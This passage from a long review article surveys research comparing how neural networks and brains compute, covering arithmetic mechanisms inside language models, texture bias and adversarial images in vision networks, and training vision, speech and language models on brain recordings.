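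They could not find the step that combines two helices into one. The obvious candidate is the school identity

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

but they were unable to isolate it in the model. Small networks trained on a related task can learn a different method, nicknamed Pizza, so the circles alone don't settle which calculation a model performs. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) also reports that models with similar representations of numbers can differ in how those representations function.

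Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found some of the missing mechanism in Llama 3.1 8B. To find the month six months after August, the model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. It does this even though it represents the months in a circle, where it might be expected to move six places round. When the researchers copied the relevant activity from questions about months into ordinary addition prompts, the model gave the predicted sum in over 60% of cases (sometimes with an extra 100, as in 114). They traced the addition to 28 neurons in one layer, in groups that each handle a circle with a different period.

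The researchers had to change the activity on these circles very strongly to control the answer, so other parts of the model probably contribute. Inferring a process from a representation is also risky, because someone who recorded only the circle of months would probably have guessed the wrong method.

Researchers still disagree about what to call these methods. Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues describe arithmetic in language models as a "bag of heuristics", a collection of rough rules in different neurons, while Kantamneni and Tegmark call it an algorithm. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) describes a unified account as still an open problem.

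### Carrying in longer sums

Language models write numbers from left to right, but the addition method taught in school works from right to left. A model that answers directly therefore needs the carry from each column before it has written that column's digit.

Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, examined how Qwen3-4B, a small Chinese model, deals with this when it adds three ten-digit numbers. They found that its activity tracks a continuous quantity instead of a whole-number carry. In 123 + 392 + 136, the tens column adds up to 14 and the units column to 11. The quantity entering the hundreds column is

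14/10 + 11/100 = 1.51

and rounding down gives the correct carry of 1. Mistakes are most common when the quantity is close to a whole number. If the two columns had each added up to 9, it would be 0.99, and a small error would turn a carry of 0 into a carry of 1.

Larger models make mistakes that fit this account. In *AI-rithmetic* (2026), Bie, Dick and colleagues at Google asked models released in 2025 to add pairs of numbers with up to 100 digits and write only the answer. GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all became less accurate as the numbers got longer. In between 63% and 92% of their errors, the model had either shifted one number sideways or got a carry wrong next to a column that added up to 9 or 10.

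A child might make either mistake, but a child who forgets to carry should do so when a column adds up to 17 as well as when it adds up to 10. GPT-5 was also more accurate when the number of digits was a multiple of three, probably because it receives digits in groups of three. Both patterns suggest that the models don't add the way schoolchildren do.

### When the model writes out its steps

Claude explained its method after it had answered. If a model writes its working first, the working becomes input for the rest of the answer, so it can affect the result.

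Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, tested this in Olmo 3, an open 7-billion-parameter model, at several stages of training. Dalton could read the carries from the model's internal activity about equally well before and after reinforcement learning. But changing that activity rarely changed the answer as expected. The better of two methods for swapping activity between sums produced the exact predicted answer in 12.5% of cases after reinforcement learning and 1.6% before it. So there is little evidence that the model uses the carries Dalton could read.

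There was better evidence that the model used the carry it wrote down. Dalton blocked the model's access to two lines of its working, the one that calculated a carry and the one that used it. After reinforcement learning, this changed the relevant digit more often than hiding two random lines did. Hiding only the second line made little difference, perhaps because the model could recover the carry from the first. Earlier versions of the model also answered more accurately when given the final model's working.

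Hiding the lines also disrupted other digits, so the effect may not come only from losing the carry. Still, the results suggest that a model can use something like the textbook method in its written working even if it does not use that method internally. Reinforcement learning could encourage this, because it rewards written steps that lead to correct answers.

A model can also leave the addition to a tool. When Bie and colleagues let Gemini 2.5 Pro run code, it usually wrote a short Python program and made far fewer mistakes. The remaining errors came from not using the tool or from copying its answer incorrectly. Python adds long numbers by carrying from one block of digits to the next, so "carried the 1" would have been a fairly good explanation of how the programs did the addition.

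## Image recognition: networks trained on labels, then on visual cortex

People label photographs by what is in them, and an image-recognition network usually learns to produce the same labels from the pixels. ImageNet, the best-known collection, has more than a million photographs in 1,000 categories, and by the mid-2010s the best networks were about as accurate on it as people. But a label such as "cat" leaves out what made the person see a cat, so a network can use any cue that works. Networks and people use quite different cues, and some researchers have tried to reduce this difference by training networks on recordings from visual cortex.

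### A cat with an elephant's skin

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) tested whether networks recognise objects by shape or by texture. These cues agree in ordinary photographs, where a cat's outline contains cat fur, so the researchers made 1,280 pictures in which they conflict, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. People saw a picture for 0.3 seconds and then chose one of 16 categories. Four networks classified the same pictures.

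| | Answers that followed shape |
|---|---|
| People | 95.9% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% |

(The percentages leave out answers that matched neither cue. There were many of these, because some of the pictures were hard for anyone to recognise.)

These pictures distinguish networks that rely on shape from those that rely on texture, just as the three-digit sum distinguished the two adding machines. The training labels fitted both cues, and the networks had mostly learned to use texture, which people hardly use. Texture was also nearly enough to label ImageNet photographs. A network limited to patches of 9 by 9 pixels, too small to show the shape of most objects, still had the right label among its top five guesses for 70% of the photographs.

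Geirhos and colleagues then redrew every ImageNet picture in the style of a randomly chosen painting and kept the labels, so that texture no longer indicated what the object was. After training on these pictures, ResNet-50 based 81% of its answers on shape, up from 22%. It was also more accurate on almost every kind of image distortion they tried, except blur. Human labels were therefore enough to teach a network to use shape, once texture no longer predicted the label.

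The original texture bias has mostly disappeared. In 2023, Google researchers reported that a vision network with 22 billion parameters followed shape in 87% of its answers on this kind of test, which is much closer to how people answer than earlier networks were.

### Adversarial images

In 2013, Christian Szegedy and colleagues described another difference. Changes to a photograph that were almost invisible to people could make a network mislabel it. In an example from *Leveraging the Human Ventral Visual Stream to Improve Neural Network Robustness* (Shao, Ma and colleagues, 2024), such a change makes a network label a llama a "Komodo lizard" with 99.63% confidence.

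Someone who can inspect the network can calculate these changes. Training moves the parameters in the direction that lowers the network's error, whereas an attack leaves the parameters alone and moves the pixels in the direction that raises it:

altered picture = original picture + ε × sign(gradient of the error)

The gradient shows how the error would respond to a small change in each pixel value, and ε is the size of the change. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 values, each between 0 and 1. Suppose a unit in the network multiplies each value by a weight of 0.01 or −0.01 and adds up the results. If an attacker raises or lowers each value by 0.015 so that every change pushes the total the same way, the total shifts by 150,528 × 0.01 × 0.015, or about 23. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out, typically shifting the total by only 0.06. A stronger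 attack, called projected gradient descent, takes many small steps of this kind.

The usual defence is adversarial training, in which developers alter pictures to fool the network throughout its training and teach it the correct labels for them. Human vision copes with such changes without special practice, which led researchers to suspect that visual cortex represents images in a way that networks could usefully copy.

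### More accurate networks, but not more brain-like ones

Networks might have become more brain-like anyway as they grew. Gokce and Schrimpf (2024) tested this in *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream* with more than 600 networks. They trained the networks themselves, whereas earlier comparisons had mostly used networks from different laboratories, trained in different ways. This let them vary the design, the size and the number of training photographs while keeping most other things the same.

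Each network received two scores. The behavioural score measured whether the network tended to confuse the same objects as primates, using 240 pictures. The brain score measured how well the network's internal activity predicted recordings from four areas of monkey visual cortex, from V1 up to inferotemporal cortex (IT), a late stage in the pathway for recognising objects. The recordings came from 205 single neurons in the two earliest areas and 256 electrodes in the two later ones. A score of 1 is the best that noise in the data allows.

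The results fitted two curves, where C is the number of arithmetic operations in training divided by 10¹³:

behaviour score = 1 − 1.4 × C^−0.06

brain score = 0.48 − 0.55 × C^−0.16

The curves give roughly these values:

| Operations in training | Behaviour | Brain |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁷ | 0.19 | 0.35 |
| 10¹⁹ | 0.39 | 0.42 |
| 10²¹ | 0.54 | 0.45 |

Gokce and Schrimpf predict that as networks grow, behavioural alignment will very slowly approach 1, while the brain score will never pass 0.48. On their curve, a behavioural score of 0.9 would take about 10³² operations, far more than any developer has used. They warn that the curves may not hold beyond the sizes they tested.

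The behaviour score also closely tracked accuracy, so some of the improvement may come from networks making fewer odd mistakes as they get better at the task, rather than from seeing more as primates do. The brain score is also an imperfect measure, because some networks scored fairly well on it before any training, when they couldn't recognise anything. Their basic design already filters images somewhat as visual cortex does.

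The brain score also levelled off when the researchers trained networks without labels, so labels are not the only reason for the plateau. These networks were trained to give similar representations to two altered versions of the same photograph.

An earlier study, *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models* (Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2023), had reached a stronger conclusion. It compared 135 existing networks with recordings from the IT cortex of two monkeys and found that the more accurate networks had become worse at predicting the neurons' responses. A network that got 84.9% of ImageNet right predicted them no better than one that got 74.3% right. The recordings showed that the neurons responded strongly to the parts of pictures containing faces, other objects and things that usually appear near faces, while the best-matching units in a highly accurate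 network responded strongly to the background.

The decline is less certain than the plateau. Linsley and colleagues' networks differed in training data, design and training method, so something other than accuracy could have caused the decline. Each monkey saw only 14 pictures, although in many positions, and the neurons came from areas that specialise in faces. When Gokce and Schrimpf controlled the training, the brain score stopped rising but did not fall. In both studies, though, better performance no longer made a network a better model of visual cortex.

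Linsley and colleagues partly fixed the problem without brain data. In an online game, people had marked the parts of about 200,000 photographs that were most useful for recognising the object. The researchers added a training penalty that grew when the network's answer depended on parts other than the ones people had marked. Six networks trained this way predicted the activity of the monkeys' neurons significantly better than the best ordinary network did, at all three recording sites. Radmard and colleagues' networks also became more like monkeys' brains when they learned the monkeys' memory errors. In both cases, a more detailed record of behaviour supplied at least part of the information that the labels had left out.

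### Training on brain activity

A more direct approach is to include the brain recordings in training. The network then has to do two things at once, and its total error is

total error = task error + α × mismatch with the brain

The task error is the usual penalty for wrong labels. The weight α sets how much the brain data influence training, and at α = 0 the network trains as normal. Mineault and colleagues compare the method with distillation, in which a small model learns to copy the internal activity of a larger one. Here the brain takes the place of the larger model.

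Li, Brendel and colleagues (2019), in *Learning From Brains How to Regularize Machines*, based the mismatch on representational similarity analysis. They scored the similarity of each pair of pictures from −1 to 1, once for the brain and once for the network. The penalty for a pair is

mismatch = (arctanh s_network − arctanh s_brain)²

where s is the similarity and arctanh is a function that makes differences near −1 and 1 count for more. Suppose two pictures have a similarity of 0.6 in the brain but only 0.2 in the network. The mismatch is (0.20 − 0.69)², or 0.24, and with α at 20, the value Li and colleagues used, it adds 4.8 to the total error. If training raises the network's similarity to 0.5, the addition falls to 0.4. Nothing in the formula tells the network which features to use. It only has to place pictures close together or far apart roughly as the brain does.

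A common alternative is to attach an encoding model and train the network to improve that model's predictions. Li and colleagues considered this a looser constraint because the encoding model's weights can hide differences. If one unit's activity doubles, halving its weight leaves every prediction the same, even though the distances between the network's representations of pictures have changed.

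### Recordings from mice and monkeys

Li and colleagues recorded about 8,000 neurons at a time in the visual cortex of mice viewing 5,100 greyscale photographs. The mice saw most of the photographs only once, so the recordings were noisy. The researchers therefore trained a small network to predict each neuron's response from the photograph, and used its less noisy predictions in place of the recordings.

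The researchers then trained a larger network to sort small greyscale pictures into ten categories. When they added heavy random noise to the pictures, the network trained with brain data got about 50% right, compared with about 20% for the same network trained without it. Using brain data reduced accuracy on clean pictures only slightly. The improvement was much smaller when the researchers used the raw mouse brain recordings instead of the output of an artificial network fitted to them.

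This result presumably comes from something about how visual cortex arranges images. It is unlikely to come from mice being better at recognising objects, since mice see fairly poorly and networks do very well on clean pictures. Li and colleagues did not know which aspect of the arrangement helped, and called this the most important open question about their method.

*Towards robust vision by multi-task learning on monkey visual cortex* (Safarani, Nix and colleagues, 2021) used recordings from 458 neurons in the V1 of two macaque monkeys that had viewed 24,075 photographs. Because V1 is an early visual area, the researchers used only the early layers of their network to predict the neurons' responses. The network was trained without distorted pictures, but it was more accurate than an ordinary network on 9 of 14 types of distortion, mainly noise, blur and digital effects such as compression.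 It did no better on simulated weather.

In 2022, Joel Dapello and colleagues used recordings from further up the visual pathway, taken from 188 neurons in monkey IT with 2,880 pictures. Under a weak attack, their network was about 21 percentage points more accurate than the same network trained without brain data on pictures similar to those the monkeys had seen, and 11 points more accurate on ordinary photographs. The attacks changed each pixel value by at most 0.001 or 0.002, less than one step on the usual 256-step brightness scale. The network's mistakes also became more like people's, which matters more than robustness for the question of process, because a network can become robust without becoming more humanlike.

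### Recordings from people

Studies with people have used fMRI and EEG. Shao and colleagues used a public collection of high-resolution fMRI scans of people looking at photographs to train a separate predictor of activity in each of seven visual regions. They then used each predictor to guide a separate network as it trained on ImageNet.

All seven networks resisted attacks better than the ones trained without brain guidance, and the benefit grew along the visual pathway. The earliest regions, V1 and V2, helped least, and a region towards the front of the pathway, in the temporal lobe, helped most. The order was the same for several kinds of attack. It also held when the researchers reused the networks to write captions, a task that had played no part in the brain-guided training. (They plotted accuracy under attack as a share of each network's accuracy on clean pictures, so the comparison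 would not show whether brain guidance had cost any accuracy to begin with.)

The networks guided by later regions also relied more on shape in pictures like the cat with elephant skin. Shao and colleagues checked whether this was a side effect of the networks becoming smoother, meaning that small changes to a picture change the error less. They trained five other networks with a stronger penalty on large weights, a standard way to make a network smoother. These became about as smooth but relied on shape less often than the networks guided by later regions.

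So the brain data changed which cues the networks used, and smoothing alone did not reproduce this change. But in 2018, repainting the training pictures without using any brain data had already made networks rely much more on shape.

In *Limited but consistent gains in adversarial robustness by co-training object recognition models*, Guo, Choksi and colleagues (2024) used EEG, which is cheaper than fMRI. The recordings came from ten people, who had each seen 16,540 photographs four times. The researchers trained 720 networks, one for each combination of 24 network designs, ten people's data and three random starting points. Each network learned to name the object in a picture and to predict the EEG signal at 17 electrodes.

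The gains were small but consistent. Networks that better predicted the EEG from around a tenth of a second after the picture appeared also tended to gain more robustness, with correlations of 0.53 to 0.61. The correlation does not prove that the brain data caused the gains, because the networks had different designs, and some designs may be good at both tasks. Designs that predicted the EEG from two particular late blocks of the network did tend to do well on both.

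Guo and colleagues also compared electrodes. The networks best predicted signals from electrodes directly over the earliest visual areas, but robustness was more closely related to how well they predicted signals from electrodes slightly further forward. The researchers concluded that later visual processing contributes more to robustness, which agrees with Shao and colleagues' result. The fMRI result is better evidence because EEG locates activity poorly.

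### Shuffled and artificial brain data

A network with an extra task might become more robust whatever the task is. To test this, researchers train control networks on brain data that no longer match the pictures. Li and colleagues measured the smallest change that would fool each of their networks, first as the largest change to any one pixel value and then as the overall size of the change (the square root of the summed squares). Higher numbers mean a more robust network:

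| Extra training target | Largest change to one value | Overall size of change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0025 | 0.09 |
| Activity of another artificial network | 0.0028 | 0.11 |
| Shuffled mouse data | 0.0030 | 0.11 |
| Real mouse data | 0.0034 | 0.13 |

The real data worked best, but shuffled data produced about half of the improvement on both measures, so the match between pictures and brain responses can explain only the other half.

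Guo and colleagues found something similar with human EEG. Real recordings improved the networks' robustness most, but shuffled recordings and random numbers also improved it somewhat. The other two studies found a clearer difference between real brain data and the controls. Shuffled V1 responses gave Safarani and colleagues' network no benefit, and Shao and colleagues' networks were about as easy to fool when guided by shuffled targets or an untrained predictor as when they had no guidance.

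These studies used different species, recording methods, networks and tests, so it is hard to tell why the controls disagree. Shuffling is also an imperfect control, because besides removing the information about the brain, it gives the network a target it cannot learn to predict from the pictures. A network trained on real brain data might do better partly because its second task is learnable.

An artificial teacher avoids this problem because its activity depends on the picture. The other network in Li and colleagues' table is one example, and it helped less than the mouse data. But that network was trained on ordinary labelled photographs, so it probably shared many of the weaknesses the researchers were trying to remove.

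Safarani and colleagues tried a more robust teacher. They first trained a network on distorted pictures, then used it to generate imitation V1 responses to undistorted ones. A new network that learned from these responses became almost as robust as its teacher for most distortions, without seeing a distorted picture. This supports the general method by showing that robustness can pass from one system to another through internal activity. But the robustness came from training an artificial network, so developers are not limited to brains as teachers.

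*Scaling Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Brain Encoding* (2026) used a stricter way to break the match between brain data and stimulus. It describes fine-tuning a network on fMRI scans of people watching films, which raised the network's score for predicting brain activity by 0.0356. The researchers then shifted each person's scans out of step with the films by at least seven hours of scanning time. Unlike shuffling individual moments, this kept the normal rhythm and scale of the signal. Fine-tuning on the shifted scans produced none of the gain and made the network's features worse. This suggests that the gain in predicting scans depended on the match with the stimulus. The experiment did not measure robustness, so it cannot explain why random numbers helped in Guo and colleagues' study.

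### Compared with adversarial training

Most of these results compare a brain-trained network with one that has no defence. Li and colleagues also give a figure for adversarial training, which protected a network much better. An attacker could fool their brain-trained network by changing each pixel value by 0.0034, or about 0.9 of a step on the 256-step brightness scale. The best adversarially trained network of the time required a change of 0.029, or about 7.4 steps, and an undefended network required 0.6 of a step.

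The comparison is not entirely fair, because adversarial training prepares a network for exactly this type of attack. Li and colleagues point out that the adversarially trained network did significantly worse on types of change it had not trained on, whereas brain data are not aimed at any one attack. They suggest combining the two methods. But anyone who mainly wants a network that resists a known attack has little reason to record from a brain. Guo and colleagues also acknowledge that their networks fall short of the best defences.

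Brain data could still be useful if they made a network process images more as the brain does, but a network's robustness is poor evidence that it does so. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) compared nine networks made robust by adversarial training with recordings from monkey V4 and IT. For each picture, the method compares which category the network's activity and the brain's activity favour, and how strongly. The robust networks had become less like ordinary networks, but they were no more like the monkeys' brains than ordinary networks were.

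Linsley and colleagues' 15 robust networks also predicted inferior temporal cortex (IT) no better than the rest. Gokce and Schrimpf found some improvement after adversarial fine-tuning, but only about as much as their curves predicted from the extra computation. A network can therefore share the brain's robustness without achieving it in the same way.

The responses of single recording sites in visual cortex may not be an especially robust training target. In *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust* (2022), researchers looked for small changes to a picture that would alter neural responses in a monkey's IT as much as possible. The sites were about as sensitive as units in adversarially trained networks. If that is right, copying these responses more exactly would not make a network much more robust than adversarial training already does. People's resistance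 to such changes would have to come from somewhere else, perhaps from the way the brain combines the responses of many neurons to reach an answer.

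## Speech and language models fine-tuned on brain scans

Researchers have also trained speech models on brain data, mainly to improve how the models represent meaning. A speech model converts a recording into patterns of activity that other software can use to transcribe the words or work out what the speaker wants. These patterns predict activity in the brain's language regions quite well, but earlier research found that this is mostly because they capture the sounds of speech, not its meaning.

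In *Improving Semantic Understanding in Speech Language Models via Brain-tuning*, Moussa, Klakow and Toneva (2024) tried to correct this by fine-tuning speech models on fMRI scans of people listening to stories. They call the method brain-tuning.

### How brain-tuning works

The scans came from a public dataset of eight people, who each heard 27 stories from the podcast *The Moth Radio Hour*, or about 6.4 hours of audio. The scanner took an image of the brain every two seconds, which gave 11,543 images per person.

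Each training example pairs one brain image with the audio that preceded it, allowing for the delay in the blood response. The speech model cuts the audio into short pieces and produces a pattern of activity for each one. An added layer averages these patterns, and an encoding model uses the averages to predict each voxel's response. The error is the squared difference between the predicted and measured responses. Researchers ordinarily adjust only the encoding model's weights to reduce this error. Brain-tuning also passes the error back into the speech model and changes its parameters, so that its activity predicts the brain's response better.

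Moussa and colleagues used only voxels that responded consistently when a person heard the same story again. That left 30,000 to 50,000 voxels per person, most of them in language regions and the rest in auditory cortex. They trained on 24 stories, used two to decide when to stop, and kept one for testing. They tuned a separate model on each person's scans.

The prediction uses an average over several seconds of speech, and the blood response is slow, so the model probably learns little from the scans about the order of the brain's steps. Fine-tuning on the scans mainly rewards the model for containing the same information as the brain.

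### The first results

The researchers fine-tuned three models with about 90 million parameters each. Two of them, Wav2Vec2.0 and HuBERT, had learned by filling in hidden stretches of audio. The third was the first half of OpenAI's Whisper, which had learned from transcribed speech.

After brain-tuning, Wav2Vec2.0 and HuBERT predicted activity in the language regions about 30% better. Whisper did not improve significantly there, and none of the models improved in the primary auditory regions.

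To find out how much of the alignment came from sound, the researchers removed everything in a model's activity that they could predict from a simple feature of the audio, such as its pitch content or the speech sounds in it. They then measured brain alignment again:

impact of the feature = 100 × (alignment before − alignment after) / alignment before

If alignment fell from 0.30 to 0.12, for example, the impact would be 60%. In the language regions, brain-tuning reduced the impact for all three models, including Whisper, so the tuned models relied less on the sound features the researchers tested.

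The researchers also tested the models on six tasks. For most of these, they trained a small classifier on the model's activity to test how easily the relevant information could be read from it. The tuned models did better at transcribing speech, recognising single words, identifying phonemes (the basic sounds of a language), matching a request such as "Wake me up at eight o'clock" to the right action, and sorting sentences into three phonetic types. On the sixth task, recognising emotion, one model improved slightly and the other two got slightly worse. The paper shows the sizes of these gains only in charts.

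Fine-tuning on almost anything might have helped, so the researchers trained other models with different targets:

| What the model learned to predict | Effect on the tasks |
|---|---|
| Matching fMRI scans | Better on five of six |
| fMRI scans in shuffled order | Generally worse than no tuning |
| Activity of a larger speech model | The same or somewhat better, but mostly behind real scans |
| Hidden stretches of the story audio | About the same as no tuning |
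| Activity of the text model Llama 2 | Better on two, and slightly ahead of real scans on both |

(The researchers tried the last two targets only with Wav2Vec2.0.)

Shuffled scans also made the models much worse at predicting brain activity. This result is clearer than in some of the vision studies, where shuffled data produced part of the benefit. It suggests that the improvement came from the match between the scan and the speech.

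However, the results for Whisper are a reason not to link brain alignment too closely to performance. The tuned version did much better on the tasks than the original, which often scored close to chance, even though its overall alignment with the language regions had not risen significantly.

### Training on several people at once

A model tuned on one person's scans may learn things peculiar to that person. Moussa and Toneva therefore tuned Wav2Vec2.0 and HuBERT on scans from three people together, each of whom had listened to about 16 hours of stories (*Brain-tuning Improves Generalizability and Efficiency of Brain Alignment in Speech Models*, 2025).

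People's brains differ in size and shape, so the researchers first mapped the scans onto a standard brain surface. They then showed the model a stretch of audio and corrected it against each person's scan in turn, using the same prediction weights for everyone. This worked better than averaging the three scans, which may discard useful signals that appear in only one person. The researchers tuned the model with low-rank adapters like those in Centaur, which changed few parameters.

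The researchers then tested the tuned models on the other five people in the dataset. Predicting a new person's scans still requires fitting an encoding model to some of that person's data. The tuned models needed about a fifth as much of this data to match the original models' best result. A model tuned on one person needed roughly twice as much as a model tuned on three. With all the available data, alignment rose by up to 50%.

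The fivefold saving applies only to the new person, after the first three have spent about 48 hours in total listening in a scanner.

The improvement also carried over to 16 people in another dataset, who had heard a different story. A model tuned directly on those 16 people did only slightly better. But prediction of the auditory cortex got slightly worse, perhaps because the much larger language regions dominated the training.

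Another group has found that the benefit of tuning on fMRI extends to predicting recordings from electrodes on the surface of the brain. Vattikonda, Vaidya and colleagues (2025) tuned a speech model called WavLM on fMRI in *Fine-tuning Speech Models on Brain Responses Strengthens Semantic Content*. Vaidya, Antonello and Huth (2026) used the same method to predict the electrode recordings in *Fine-tuning language encoding models on slow fMRI improves prediction for fast ECoG*. The recordings came from nine patients listening to a podcast, none of whom had contributed to the fMRI data.

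The tuned models predicted the electrode signals better, including changes much too fast for fMRI to measure. The gains were small, with prediction error falling by 1.16% for slow changes and 0.6% for faster ones. But they are good evidence that the models learned something about brain responses to speech, and not just quirks of blood flow or of the three people in the scanner.

The improvement barely changed when the researchers kept only one fMRI time point every four seconds, so the model can't have learned the fast steps directly from the scans. More likely, WavLM already represented fast changes in speech, and tuning gave more weight to the ones that matter to the brain.

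### Are the gains about meaning?

Moussa and Toneva report that tuning on several people's brain scans also improved performance on "semantic tasks", which depend on what words mean. They tested two, identifying phonemes and sorting sentences into phonetic types. A sentence's type depends on whether it was included in the collection to bring out differences in dialect, to cover many speech sounds in few words, or to add natural variety. A listener could do quite well at either task without understanding the language.

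The researchers chose these tasks because they were the two that improved in the first study when a speech model learned to copy Llama 2 or an older text model, GPT-2. Text models contain rich information about meaning, so meaning might help with tasks that benefit from copying them.

But text models also contain information about spelling, which is closely related to pronunciation. That could explain why copying one helps with phonemes. The same test would also imply that matching a request to an action depends less on meaning than naming phonemes does, which is hard to believe.

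The request task is better evidence, and brain-tuning did improve performance on it. But a model could still do well by recognising a word like "wake" and associating it with setting an alarm. Moussa and colleagues cite a study in which speech models relied on sound rather than meaning for this kind of task.

They also compared a model's representations of words that sound alike ("divine" and "divide") with those of words that have related meanings ("divine" and "god"). In the later layers of the tuned models, the representations of words with related meanings became more similar relative to those of words that sound alike. This is more direct evidence about meaning than the phoneme scores are.

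The gains probably involve more than sound, and the test that removed sound features also supports this. But that test covered only four kinds of feature and removed only what a linear formula could predict. It did not cover properties of whole words, such as how long or common they are, so some of the gains could come from better recognition of words, without much understanding of what a sentence means.

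### Compared with ordinary training data

The first study improved its models with only 6.4 hours of stories, less than 0.7% of the 960 hours of audio on which Wav2Vec2.0 and HuBERT had originally trained. A brain-tuned HuBERT with 90 million parameters also came close to an untuned version with 320 million, both in predicting brain activity and on the tasks.

However, the benefit on the tasks shrank as the models got larger. Commercial developers also have far more ordinary data than brain scans. According to Moussa and colleagues, OpenAI trained Whisper on 680,000 hours of transcribed audio. The 48 hours of scanning in the 2025 study is about 0.007% of that. More scans should help, but Vaidya and colleagues found that improvement grew with the logarithm of the number of stories, so each doubling of the number of stories adds the same gain.

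Copying Llama 2 was about as good as brain-tuning on the two phonetic tasks in both studies, and a developer can run Llama 2 on as many hours of transcribed speech as they like, without a scanner or volunteers. In the 2025 study, however, brain-tuning improved brain alignment more than copying Llama 2 did, and copying stopped helping as the data grew. Brain scans are therefore most useful for building a better model of the brain. These results give little reason to use them just to build a better speech recogniser.

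### Lowering brain alignment on purpose

If brain-like representations help a model process language, removing them should make the model worse at it. Merlin and Toneva (2026), in *When Language Models Lose Their Mind*, tested this on three small text models: BERT, GPT-2 and the one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2. The scans came from people reading a chapter of *Harry Potter* or stories from *The Moth Radio Hour*.

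The researchers attached a part that tried to predict the scans from the model's activity. Training improved this part's predictions, but changed the rest of the model to make its activity less useful for predicting the brain. At the same time, the model continued training on word prediction with the same text. A control model was trained the same way, but with the scans in shuffled order.

The researchers compared the two models only when the procedure had significantly reduced brain alignment while keeping word prediction about equally good. They then trained classifiers on the models' activity for more than 200 language datasets. One type of task is to tell "the cucumber was hurled" from "the cucumber were hurled". A model won a dataset if it did significantly better than the other.

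On average, the control won more often than the model with reduced alignment. The difference was significant for BERT and Llama with both sets of scans. For GPT-2, it just missed significance with *Harry Potter* (p = 0.055), and the results for the *Moth* stories were inconsistent. The procedure had removed less brain alignment there. Win rates don't measure how much better the winning model was.

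Merlin and Toneva conclude that brain alignment is important for linguistic competence. Their evidence is more than a correlation, because they changed the alignment and performance fell. But they could not remove brain alignment on its own. The brain responds to words and grammar, so information about them helps to predict brain scans. Removing whatever predicts the scans also removes some of this information, which leaves the classifiers less information to use.

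The same would happen with the adding machine that looks up its answers in a table. Suppose a sensor reading in the column adder rose with the size of the sum, and someone removed from the table machine everything that predicted that reading. The table machine would get worse at addition, although it had never carried a digit. The experiment therefore shows that the brain and the models share information that is useful for language, but not that they process it in the same way. The control also removed less information from the models, because it used shuffled scans, which had no real link to the text.

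The researchers also tuned the models in the usual direction, to predict the scans better. These models beat the control in all six combinations of model and dataset, and had a significant overall advantage over the original, untuned model in four. The exceptions were BERT and GPT-2 tuned on *Harry Potter*, and the paper acknowledges that the untuned model stayed ahead in some settings.

For anyone who wants to improve a language model, the comparison with the untuned model matters more than the one with the control, because the control had been through an unusual procedure that may have harmed it. The four positive results are encouraging, but they come from small models and from classifiers trained on the models' activity. They don't show that the models would write or reason better.

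### Attempts with other text models and larger ones

Rahbar (2026), in *The Score Is Not the Structure*, found no such benefit. Rahbar fine-tuned three Pythia text models, with 160 million to 1.4 billion parameters, on 627 sentences that people had read in a scanner. During training, the models had to arrange the sentences in their internal activity roughly as the brain did, while still predicting words.

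This raised the similarity score from 0.10 to 0.34, against an estimated ceiling of 0.54. But models trained on shuffled scans or random numbers recovered 83% to 92% of the score. Real scans added a small but statistically reliable amount. Rahbar detected no improvement from brain data on BLiMP, a test of English grammar.

The high scores with meaningless targets are less of a problem for the speech studies. Rahbar measured similarity on the same sentences used for training, whereas Moussa and colleagues used a story their models had not been trained on, and shuffled scans made those models worse. The grammar result conflicts more directly with Merlin and Toneva's, but 627 sentences is very little text, and the two studies used different models and tests. An earlier project, *Inducing human like biases in moral reasoning LMs*, also had little success. Its untuned models had slightly higher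 brain scores than the fine-tuned ones, though the difference was within the margin of error.

The method does carry over to much larger models for predicting brain activity. *Scaling Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Brain Encoding* reports better predictions from all nine models tested, which had 4.7 billion to 104 billion parameters and could process video, sound and text. The correlation between predicted and scanned activity rose by 0.032 to 0.066. For a person whose scans were not used in the tuning, the model kept 97% of the gain. The study did not test whether the models got better at using language.

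A large language model can also ignore brain data when it has an easier way to lower its error. *The Capacity of Thought* (2026) describes an attempt to make a one-billion-parameter Llama model reconstruct text from fMRI scans. The model mostly ignored the noisy scans and relied on its ability to predict text. Brain-tuning is a different task, but any method that trains a model on brain data and text together has to prevent the same shortcut.

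### Brain-tuned models as model organisms

Brain-tuned models could be useful to neuroscience even if they never lead to better products. In *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms*, an essay for the neuroscience magazine *The Transmitter*, Toneva (2026) argues that researchers should treat AI models the way biologists treat mice or fruit flies. Although nobody designed these animals to test theories of the brain, biologists study how they work, interfere with parts of them, and check whether what they learn applies to people.

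Toneva's main example shows that a high brain score alone can mislead. Text models can predict activity in the auditory cortex even though they were never trained on speech. When Toneva's group disrupted the part of a text model's activity that represented word length, the model could no longer make this prediction. Longer written words tend to have more sounds, so the model had been using the number of letters to predict the brain's response to sound.

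Toneva proposes brain-tuning models that are too unlike the brain to be good model organisms, so that researchers could look inside the tuned models for new hypotheses about the brain. Moussa and Toneva (2025), in *Brain-tuned Speech Models Better Reflect Speech Processing Stages in the Brain*, give one reason to think this could work. Ordinary speech models represent meaning best in their middle layers and poorly in their late ones, whereas the brain's processing moves from sound towards meaning. After tuning, the late layers matched the brain's meaning-related regions better, so the order of the layers became closer to the brain's order of processing.

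Brain-tuning also makes a high brain score less informative, because the model was trained to predict brain activity. Centaur's match to human choices is less informative for the same reason, since it was trained on human choices. Better evidence comes from results that training did not directly reward, such as the order of the layers or how well the model predicts electrode recordings.

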